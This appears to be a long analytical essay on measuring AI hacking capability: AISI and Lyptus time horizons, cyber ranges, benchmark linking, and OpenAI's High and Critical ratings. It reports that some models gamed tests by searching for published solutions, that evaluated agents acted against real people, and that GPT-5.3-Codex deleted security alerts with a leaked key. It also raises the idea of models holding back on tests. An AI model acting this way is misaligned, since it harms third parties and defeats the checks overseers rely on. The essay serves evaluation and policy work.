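AISI had said that its exponential curve was neither a prediction nor a law, and in May it couldn't tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Later models have solved much harder tests, which makes a one-off jump less likely. Those tests are cyber ranges, though, so they don't provide a new doubling time.

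A February forecast based on the 4.7-month doubling time would have correctly predicted that models would improve, but far underestimated how much they would improve over the next two months. A forecast based on the November estimate would have been further off. This was the trend's first serious test on new models, and the error was large enough to matter to anyone planning a few months ahead.

### Six long tasks and few models

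AISI recalculated its 4.7-month estimate leaving out each model in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests the estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, but the check doesn't test the human times, the choice of tasks, the token limit or the assumption that growth is exponential. The estimate had moved by more than three months between November and February, several times the width of that range.

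Estimates for the strongest models depend on the six longest tasks, for which AISI has few measured human times. With so few tasks, one that happens to suit AI can noticeably raise a model's horizon. The longest task takes experts 12 hours, so a model that solves everything could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150 hours.

METR has the same difficulty with software. According to *The Customer Is the Builder*, METR's fitting rule excludes models with a 50% horizon of more than 16 hours. The exclusion makes sense because the tasks can't measure horizons that long. But it also makes the fitted trend least informative when progress is fastest, because the doubling time won't reflect any faster improvement among the excluded models.

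AISI's suite has also changed over time. By July 2026 it had 96 tasks, and AISI used 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. This fixed core is a sensible way to add harder tasks while keeping results comparable. But only 8 of the 70 are at expert level, the highest of four difficulty levels, while 43 are at the two lowest, where strong models have little room to improve.

AISI's published scores for the same model also vary a little. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. Riegler and colleagues report that at the end of April 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. Comparing GPT-5.5's score with the original 73% would put Mythos Preview ahead, although GPT-5.5 scored higher in the later results. As with the companies'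 repeated tests, comparing scores from a single report is safer.

### The cap on effort

AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, which makes its results understate what models can do. But without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

The cap probably affects the trend as well as the level. AISI finds that recent models benefit more than older ones from a higher cap, so the gap between what a model can do with 2.5 million tokens and what it can do with 100 million is widening. If so, the doubling time without a cap would be shorter than 4.7 months. But under a cap, a model's horizon would also rise if its developer made it use fewer tokens for the same work, without making it capable of anything new.

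The cost of a fixed number of tokens also varies widely between models. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could make one such attempt with Opus 4.6 or about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A trend measured at constant cost could therefore look quite different from one measured at a constant number of tokens.

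AISI partly solves this by keeping two records. One covers its easier tasks at 2.5 million tokens, for models going back to November 2022. The other covers its practitioner and expert tasks at up to 50 million tokens, for models since August 2025. The longer record is better for measuring the pace of change, and the newer one better reflects what a determined attacker could achieve.

Lyptus Research tested GPT-5.3 Codex with two token limits. The model's 50% time horizon was 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, The Decoder reports. The researchers concluded that they were probably still underestimating the pace of progress.

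Some of that increase may not come from the extra tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus Research reran only the tasks the model had failed. The model kept all its successes and got a second attempt at everything else, which would raise its score even with the same token limit.

The fitted curve gives an idea of how much a second attempt could add. Suppose the extra tokens made no difference and the two attempts were independent. A model that solves a task 29% of the time would then have a 50% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts, so the new horizon would be the task length at which the original curve falls to 29%.

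The distance to that point depends on b. If b is 1, the point is 1.8 times the original horizon, so a second attempt would raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to 5.7. If b is 0.7, a second attempt would raise it to 7.4 hours, and if b is 0.5, to 10.5 hours, the same as the horizon reported with five times as many tokens.

Real attempts aren't independent, as the repeated runs on XBOW's benchmark showed, so a second attempt usually adds less than this. Some runs must also have failed because the model ran out of tokens, and a higher limit would help those runs. So the second attempt probably explains a substantial part of the increase, but not all of it. Lyptus Research could check how much it explains by rerunning the same failures with two million tokens and comparing the results.

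Another reason to be careful with the 10.5-hour estimate is that it extends the curve beyond the study's tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 6.8 hours. The estimate supports the claim that a cap of two million tokens hides a lot of ability, but it is a poor measure of how much.

### AISI's cyber ranges

Most tasks in these suites cover one skill at a time, so AISI uses its cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without help.

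The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The attacker starts with access to the network. Most models get 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The figures for Kimi K3 and the leading American models come from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability.

| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
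|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not given | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models compared with Kimi K3 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed distinguishes models even when none of them finishes an attack. Opus 4.6 and an older model might both complete no attacks, but one may get much further than the other. The steps aren't equally hard, though, so going from 16 to 22 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 22 to 28.

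The Last Ones also gives a rough estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, got about as far as Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. AISI reported that open models lag by four to seven months, with the lower figure coming from the narrow tasks and the higher one from The Last Ones. AISI trusts the narrow tasks more because there are many more of them. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, the same as its doubling time, so the best open model had about half the horizon of the best closed one.

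Mythos Preview appears twice in the table because AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from later in its development. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first had never completed it. A chart that plots one point per model name could therefore be misleading.

Ten attempts are too few to measure such a change well. A model with a 45% success rate would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The difference between three and six could therefore be due to luck, although the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

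AISI's early ranges have no security staff to respond to an attack, and they do not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded from its April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Even a perfect record on such a range would not show how often the model would be caught.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, with the security firm SpecterOps. It was meant to be a better test, and AISI followed many of the practices recommended for real networks. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that finished. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

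Besides running known tools, the models had to form hypotheses, carry out experiments and build or repair tools of their own, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the range's setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching.

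Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol but too easy for both newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rates show a large improvement, but they don't distinguish the two newer models from each other and won't distinguish either from a better model.

Time and cost still distinguish models that can solve the range. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve it, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168, making the newer model almost three times as fast and about 60% cheaper. AISI could keep its ranges useful for longer by tracking these figures, although they also depend on how quickly OpenAI's computers run the model and what OpenAI charges for it.

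### RAND's retest

An earlier study by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, provides a check that doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Participants had eight hours to solve CTF challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with some background in security.

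Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

Both studies used the same challenges, but in 2025 a person did the work with advice from a chatbot, while in 2026 an agent did nearly all of it. The difference in results therefore reflects both better models and the move from chatbots to agents. RAND would have to run an August 2025 model in Claude Code to separate the two effects. Someone who wants to know what an unskilled attacker can do may not need that separation, because such an attacker gets both improvements at once.

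The retest also shows the limits of human time as a measure of difficulty. A challenge that a novice can't solve in eight hours may take an expert one hour, and the time-horizon method would count it as a one-hour task. RAND's result is therefore consistent with Lyptus Research's estimate of about three hours for Opus 4.6, but it doesn't confirm that number.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that CTF challenges may be close to saturation and that future tests need defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Such tests would be more realistic but harder to repeat. Their results would depend on the defenders' skill, so the defenders would have to stay the same from year to year, as the tasks and scaffold do now.

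### Shortcuts and changes in the test environment

A model can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Peters caught several models searching the web for published solutions to CTF challenges and had to restrict their internet access. In RAND's retest, one model used what a different model had already done to the target, which saved it time and money. A real attacker might do the same, but reusing that work makes the second model look more capable than it would on a fresh copy of the target.

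Newer models may be better at finding shortcuts, in which case some of the apparent growth in hacking skill would be growth in the ability to exploit the test. A model that recognises a test could also hold back, which would make its measured horizon too short. Success rates alone don't reveal either problem, so testers have to read the records of what the models did.

AISI had a more serious incident in 2026. It gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few attempts the agents used that access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring attempts in real time. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

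These changes were necessary, but they could affect the series. An agent that can no longer download a tool or look up documentation may score lower than an equally capable agent did in the spring. AISI could measure the difference by rerunning an older model under the new controls, if the developer still makes that model available. In 2025, Peters couldn't test GPT-4 or the early Claude and Gemini models because their developers had withdrawn them.

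## Joining scattered results into one scale

Timing experts is the expensive part of a time-horizon study. A cheaper approach is to mathematically link results that companies and researchers have already published. The raw percentages aren't enough because some tests are harder than others, so an analyst has to estimate how much harder one test is than another. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in cybersecurity, lists the best scores on many hacking benchmarks but warns against using them to rank systems across benchmarks.

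### Abilities, difficulties and anchors

Item response theory, the exam designers' method behind time horizons, also works without human times. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, has one equation:

log-odds of success = model's ability − test's difficulty

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds (successes divided by failures). A success rate of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 73% gives 1 and 88% gives 2.

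Suppose one company reports that model A solves half of its tasks, and another company reports that model B solves half of a different set. Under the Rasch model, each model's ability then equals the difficulty of its test. Model B could still be far better than model A if the second company's tasks are far harder. Adding 5 to both model B's ability and its test's difficulty would leave every predicted score the same. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that the Rasch model makes difficulties comparable only "up to a constant shift". If two series have no model and no task in common, that shift can't be determined by collecting more data from either series.

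An anchor, something that two tests share, makes it possible to put their results on one scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that exam designers use questions that appear in both exams or people who take both. For AI hacking, shared models are the more practical anchor, because a company can keep its tasks secret and still test a model that everyone else can buy. For example, XBOW, Irregular, AISI, and Dhakal and colleagues have all tested GPT-5.5.

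### GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on two tests

XBOW ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its private set of frozen applications, and Dhakal and colleagues ran both models on XBOW's 104 public challenges with Codex as the scaffold. The link drawn below between the two tests is an illustrative calculation from the published percentages, and neither group reported it as a finding.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Rise in log-odds |
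|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW's frozen applications | 60% (log-odds 0.41) | 90% (2.20) | 1.79 |
| 104 public challenges | 67.3% (0.72) | 92.3% (2.48) | 1.76 |

The improvement in log-odds is almost identical on the two tests, although in percentage points it is larger on XBOW's private test (30 points) than on the public one (25). Both models score about 0.3 log-odds lower on the private test, so it is harder by that amount.

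With that number, an analyst can predict scores that neither group has published. Opus 4.6 passed 82% of Ziegler's private tasks, so it should solve about 86% of the public challenges. GPT-5.2 solved 79.8% of the public challenges, so it should pass about 75% of the private tasks. Running either model on the other set would show whether its predicted score is accurate.

The agreement suggests that the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about the same size across different tasks and scaffolds, which linking requires. But the evidence is weak, because with only two models each test gives a single difference, and two differences can match by chance. The 1.76 also comes from only 104 challenges, so sampling error alone could move it by more than half a point in either direction.

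Differences in budget also make the results hard to compare. Dhakal and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a much higher spending limit than GPT-5. If GPT-5.5 gets credit only for the challenges it solved within GPT-5's limit, the rise shrinks from 1.76 to about 1.1, or to about 0.5 if that count covers two passes rather than one. Neither figure would match XBOW's 1.79. XBOW limits actions rather than dollars, so it isn't clear which of these figures to compare with its result. XBOW also hasn't published its scaffold, which may suit one of the models better than the other.

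### XBOW's results from 2025 and 2026

The same method can correct for the break in XBOW's own series. GPT-5 passed 79% of the tasks in the results that de Moor and Ziegler published in August 2025 and 60% in those from April 2026. Its log-odds fell from 1.32 to 0.41, so the newer test is harder by 0.92 log-odds. Adding 0.92 to the log-odds of every 2026 result puts all the models on one scale, where zero means a 50% pass rate on the 2025 test. This is also an illustration, and XBOW has not endorsed it.

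| Published | Model or alloy | Passed | Log-odds on the joined scale | Equivalent on the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 25% | −1.10 | 12% |
| Mid-2025 | Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | −0.41 | 21% |
| Mid-2025 | Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 0.20 | 33% |
| August 2025 and April 2026 | GPT-5 | 79%, then 60% | 1.32 | 60% |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 82% | 2.44 | 82% |
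| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 90% | 3.12 | 90% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | About 90% | 3.07 | About 90% |

The joined curve rises steeply. Between the best alloy of mid-2025 and GPT-5.5, the odds of finding a vulnerability grew about 18-fold.

Reading the 0.92 as a difference in difficulty assumes that XBOW changed neither its scaffold nor its scoring between August and April. The curve itself would not be affected if XBOW improved its platform and every model gained equally, because GPT-5's later score would include that gain and the link would cancel it out. Changes that helped some models more than others would distort the curve.

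In Ziegler's tests, Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 under an action limit but better under a token limit. If XBOW had switched from an action limit to a token limit and used Opus 4.7 as its only anchor, Opus 4.7's score would have risen, the new test would have seemed easier than it was, and every other model on the new test would have received too low a rating.

A single anchor cannot reveal such an error. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a more robust procedure that links test periods through a whole set of anchors. It drops anchors with unstable estimates, gives more weight to those with more data, and includes the link's uncertainty in the final results. The anchors need to be stable only as a group, so one odd result has less effect. XBOW's published series has one anchor. If each of its task sets has about 100 tasks, sampling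 error could move the 0.92 by about 0.6 in either direction, and all the 2026 models would move with it.

Both calculations also treat hacking ability as a single number. XBOW (2025) compared how often Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved each challenge and found a rank correlation of only 0.46, where 1 would mean that the order of difficulty was the same for both models. A new task set could therefore favour one model even if the average difficulty stayed the same.

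### Linking many benchmarks

With more models and more tests, one odd result matters less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks of all kinds using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. They used this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

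Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Under the Rasch model, every test has the same slope, an assumption that can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have equal difficulty but different slopes. On Epoch's capability scale, a model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

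A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the published ones as closely as possible. Since shifting or stretching the whole scale wouldn't change the predictions, Ho and colleagues fixed one old benchmark at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks.

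Two tests can be linked even if no model took both. OpenAI ran one version of its CTF test on o3 and earlier models and a rebuilt version on GPT-5 and later ones. But o3 and GPT-5 both have scores on other benchmarks, which can link the two versions.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Their capability scores also account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Based on that relationship, a gain of 0.55 units a year means the time horizon doubles every four or five months. This conversion depends on timing experts because it uses METR's horizons, although the capability scores themselves do not.

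Policymakers could also use a joined scale to tell when progress is speeding up. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

The method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks when they are new and most models score near zero. A model that then does well on one of them may receive too much credit until more results come in.

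Epoch AI now uses a later version of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But the ECI measures general ability, and only two of the 59 benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Cybench and ExploitBench, are specifically about hacking.

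### A joined scale for hacking

In June 2026 Epoch AI tried the method on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to settle the argument over Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but both were probably ahead of the trend.

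Epoch AI's work is the best evidence that scattered results can be combined after the tests have been run. Its inputs included XBOW's frozen applications, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, and academic benchmarks. Epoch AI didn't have to ask any of these organisations to use the same tasks or scaffold.

Combining results is awkward when publishers haven't planned for it. Epoch AI had to read some scores, including XBOW's, off charts. It couldn't confirm further details with XBOW, but Irregular did confirm that CyScenarioBench results from different AI labs were comparable. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. ExploitGym's developers thought that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allowed the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

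The scale also uses results from outside the companies. AISI contributed two cyber ranges and its CTF tasks, with each of the four difficulty levels as a separate benchmark. Lyptus Research contributed its runs of two other benchmarks, which included many older models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also ahead of AISI's own fitted trend, but this isn't fully independent confirmation because the joined scale includes AISI's results.

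Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a later version of the scale with 34 additional cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI offers the processed results for download, so anyone could leave out the data from AISI and Lyptus Research and recalculate the scale. If the ranking and confidence intervals barely changed, that would strongly support the view that company results were enough.

The Cyber ECI doesn't provide a long-term growth rate for hacking, because the method stretches each specialised scale to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. If hacking ability had grown twice as fast as general ability for years, the Cyber ECI wouldn't show it. It can reveal a sudden jump, as with Mythos Preview, or show that one company's models are unusually good at hacking for their general ability. Forecasters still need the fixed task suites or a differently constructed scale to estimate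 a doubling time.

### From difficulty to human time

*BRIDGE* attaches human times to a joined scale. It uses the same kind of formula as Ho and colleagues, who used only each benchmark's average score, but it estimates the difficulty of every task separately. Its researchers, led by Fengyuan Liu and Jay Gala, fitted a line relating estimated difficulty to the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, and the line accounts for 81% of the variation.

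They then used the line to predict human times for Cybench's hacking challenges. For 92.3% of the challenges, the predicted time was between half and twice that of the first human team to solve the challenge. Two language models that estimated the times from the task descriptions mostly guessed too high. But even without the unsolved challenges, the predictions explained only 45% of the variation in Cybench times, much less than on METR's tasks. The method gives a reasonable idea of a challenge's length but doesn't reliably order challenges of similar length.

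*BRIDGE* also gives a doubling time of about six months, but for models' general ability, mostly on software and office tasks, rather than for hacking.

The researchers had results for 51% of the possible pairs of model and task. When they deleted 70% of those results at random and repeated the analysis, the new difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. A joined scale can therefore work with many results missing, as long as enough models and tasks overlap. But companies don't leave gaps at random, so their data could cause larger errors.

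### What a company would have to publish

For outsiders to link its results reliably, a company would have to publish at least five things:

- The exact model, including the version, reasoning setting and test date. Epoch AI had to treat the two versions of Mythos Preview as separate models.
- The version of the scaffold. A version number is enough to show whether two results came from the same software, and it reveals nothing about how the software works.
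- The budget, in tokens, dollars or actions, and the number of attempts. Reporting more than one unit would let readers correct for models that take unusually large or small steps.
- The result of each attempt at each task. Code numbers can stand in for the task descriptions, so the tasks can stay secret. With these results, an outsider can calculate margins of error and slopes, and can use any tasks that survive from one version of the test to the next as extra anchors.
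- The score of at least one anchor model that other testers have also used, rerun whenever the tasks or scaffold change.

None of this would be very expensive. Dhakal and colleagues published a table with one row for each of their 1,456 attempts, and running GPT-5 once through the 104 challenges cost them about $28. They recommend that future papers also report excluded tasks, local repairs and the score of an ordinary coding agent using the same model. XBOW already publishes the model and the action limit, and it reran GPT-5 in 2026. It would mainly need to add scaffold versions and task-level results.

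An open model that testers can store is a safer anchor, because developers withdraw old models. XBOW and AISI have both tested the open model GLM-5.2, which could serve as an anchor.

The anchor's score must also be well away from 0% and 100%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the test can't show how far apart the models are. On ExploitGym, the same two models scored 42.4% and 30.3%, a gap of about 0.5 in log-odds. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Test makers therefore have to add harder tasks while some models still get mid-range scores on the old ones.

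### Selective publication and live targets

Linking can't recover results that companies never published. If vendors write mostly about the models that did well, a joined scale might place those models correctly and still make it look as if nearly every release brings an improvement. Chance makes this worse, because a model that scores well by luck is more likely to get a blog post. Adding more vendors that publish the same way wouldn't correct the error.

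Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only their best scores. Epoch AI therefore runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are flattering. This new data reduces the bias, but collecting it is a separate task from linking existing results.

Live targets pose a more basic problem, because a bug count can't be converted into a success rate, so it has no log-odds. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations and found 142% more in April 2026 than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. It kept these counts out of the Cyber ECI. The rise coincided with both Mythos Preview and Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in usage credits for searching important software, and Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of the better model from that of the extra spending.

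An anchor model wouldn't help much either, unless the company had saved the unpatched code for it to search.

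## Use in forecasts, risk thresholds and government decisions

A doubling time can help a government estimate when the best models' time horizon will reach eight hours, but it can't help the government decide whether eight hours matters or how to respond. A capability threshold specifies in advance what level of capability matters and how to respond to it, though someone still has to judge from test results whether a model has reached that level.

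### Thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can attack many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a single high-level goal.

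Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards against misuse and protect the model from theft. It also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model widely inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A committee of company leaders recommends what to do, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

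OpenAI chose these levels to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No benchmark measures such harm, so the company has to pick tests that it thinks will show when a model is close to being able to cause it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, calls the High level vague and objects to the word "automating", because AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. The objection is reasonable, since a model that made a skilled team twice as productive might still fail every test in which it has to attack alone.

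The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and for automated research. None is specifically about hacking. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if competitors ignore them.

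Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a trend. The company will consider the threshold met if, among other things, it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The earlier rate is the fastest progress over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly to the research. Applying this test requires comparable results for several generations. OpenAI's hacking levels, by contrast, depend only on what a model can do.

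### The rating of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking, the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the rating was a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It also reports that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whole operations.

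OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It measures exploitation with professional-level CTF tasks, complete attacks with its own cyber range, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications. Each test has a "canary threshold", a score that serves as a warning.

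A High model should pass all three tests, so a model that fails one isn't High. Passing all three doesn't prove that a model is High, because CTF tasks are isolated exercises, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range has no defenders who could interrupt an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI couldn't rule out that it was High, so it applied the safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious in public, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

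CyScenarioBench wasn't one of the three tests used for the rating, so GPT-5.3-Codex's failure on it doesn't contradict the rating. But the failure shows how much the rating depended on OpenAI's choice of tests. If OpenAI had measured complete attacks with CyScenarioBench instead of its own range, and set a pass mark above zero, the model would have failed and OpenAI could have ruled out High.

OpenAI's range had 15 scenarios by then, four of them new. The table separates the new scenarios from the old ones and adds results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came out a month later.

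| Model | Treated as High | Older range scenarios solved | New range scenarios solved | CyScenarioBench challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | No | 9 of 11 | 0 of 4 | Not given |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 7 of 11 | Not given | 1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 8 of 11 | 0 of 4 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | 10 of 11 | 2 of 4 | None |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Yes | 10 of 11 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 11 |

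OpenAI calls GPT-5.3-Codex a clear step up on the range, where it solved 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But on the older scenarios, it solved only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI also ran two earlier models on the new scenarios, so the comparison with them is fair. A scenario counts as solved if the model succeeds once in 16 attempts. This rule is lenient, since a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would have a 56% chance of passing.

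The evidence on consistency is weaker. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it wasn't consistent enough. But it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. If CVE-Bench was the test that kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, a very small improvement changed the rating.

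Irregular reran some of its Atomic Tasks on the older models for the system card. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI didn't treat as High, scored 100% on network attacks, 80% on vulnerability research and 53% on evasion. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better in any of the three categories. These results give no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached a new level, although they don't prove that the older model was better, because the scaffolds differed. Irregular called the High rating "a conservative deployment posture".

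Some of what OpenAI saw during testing is more worrying than the scores. In one scenario, the model had to avoid triggering alerts but failed. It then found a key that someone had left in a log, used it to get into the system that collected the alerts, deleted them and retrieved the flag. OpenAI fixed the mistake and the model couldn't solve the repaired scenario, so the table counts the scenario as a failure, even though an attacker on a real network would look for this kind of mistake.

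OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 Thinking the same rating as the previous model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The new model did slightly worse on OpenAI's range and on CVE-Bench but better on CyScenarioBench, where it solved five of the 11 challenges, with an average success rate of 11%. The important change came in February judging by OpenAI's ratings, but in March judging by CyScenarioBench.

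OpenAI's precaution is still easy to defend. If it was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, the downside was extra monitoring, identity checks for people who often used the model for risky security work, and some requests being sent to a weaker model. Releasing a truly High model without those safeguards could have been much worse. But 5 February is the date when OpenAI could no longer use its chosen tests to rule out that AI could automate attacks on hardened targets. A forecaster shouldn't treat it as the date when AI gained that ability.

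### OpenAI's forecast of the High level

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High level but expected models to cross it "in the near future". OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* bases this expectation on the rise in CTF scores from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company was therefore planning as though each new model could reach High. It judged that the next one, GPT-5.2-Codex, still hadn't, and GPT-5.3-Codex followed about three months after the November forecast.

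The forecast came true, but its accuracy is hard to measure because it had no date or probability and OpenAI decided whether the event had happened. The forecast was also based on professional CTF tasks, but the range score changed most when the rating changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 27 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on the range and no better on the CTF tasks.

The CTF trend could not have continued for long anyway. The score rose from 27% to 76%, or about 2.1 in log-odds, and another three months at that pace would have brought it to 96%, close to the maximum. Some of the rise may also have come from using more tokens per task. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to keep working after filling its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, so it could use millions of tokens on one task.

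Even so, the forecast was useful. OpenAI spent months developing the safeguards it applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, so it had to start before the test results arrived. A company preparing safeguards needs to know roughly when it will need them, and a crude trend was good enough for that.

### Astra and the Critical level

Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out abilities at the next level, Critical, in an unreleased model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

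Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

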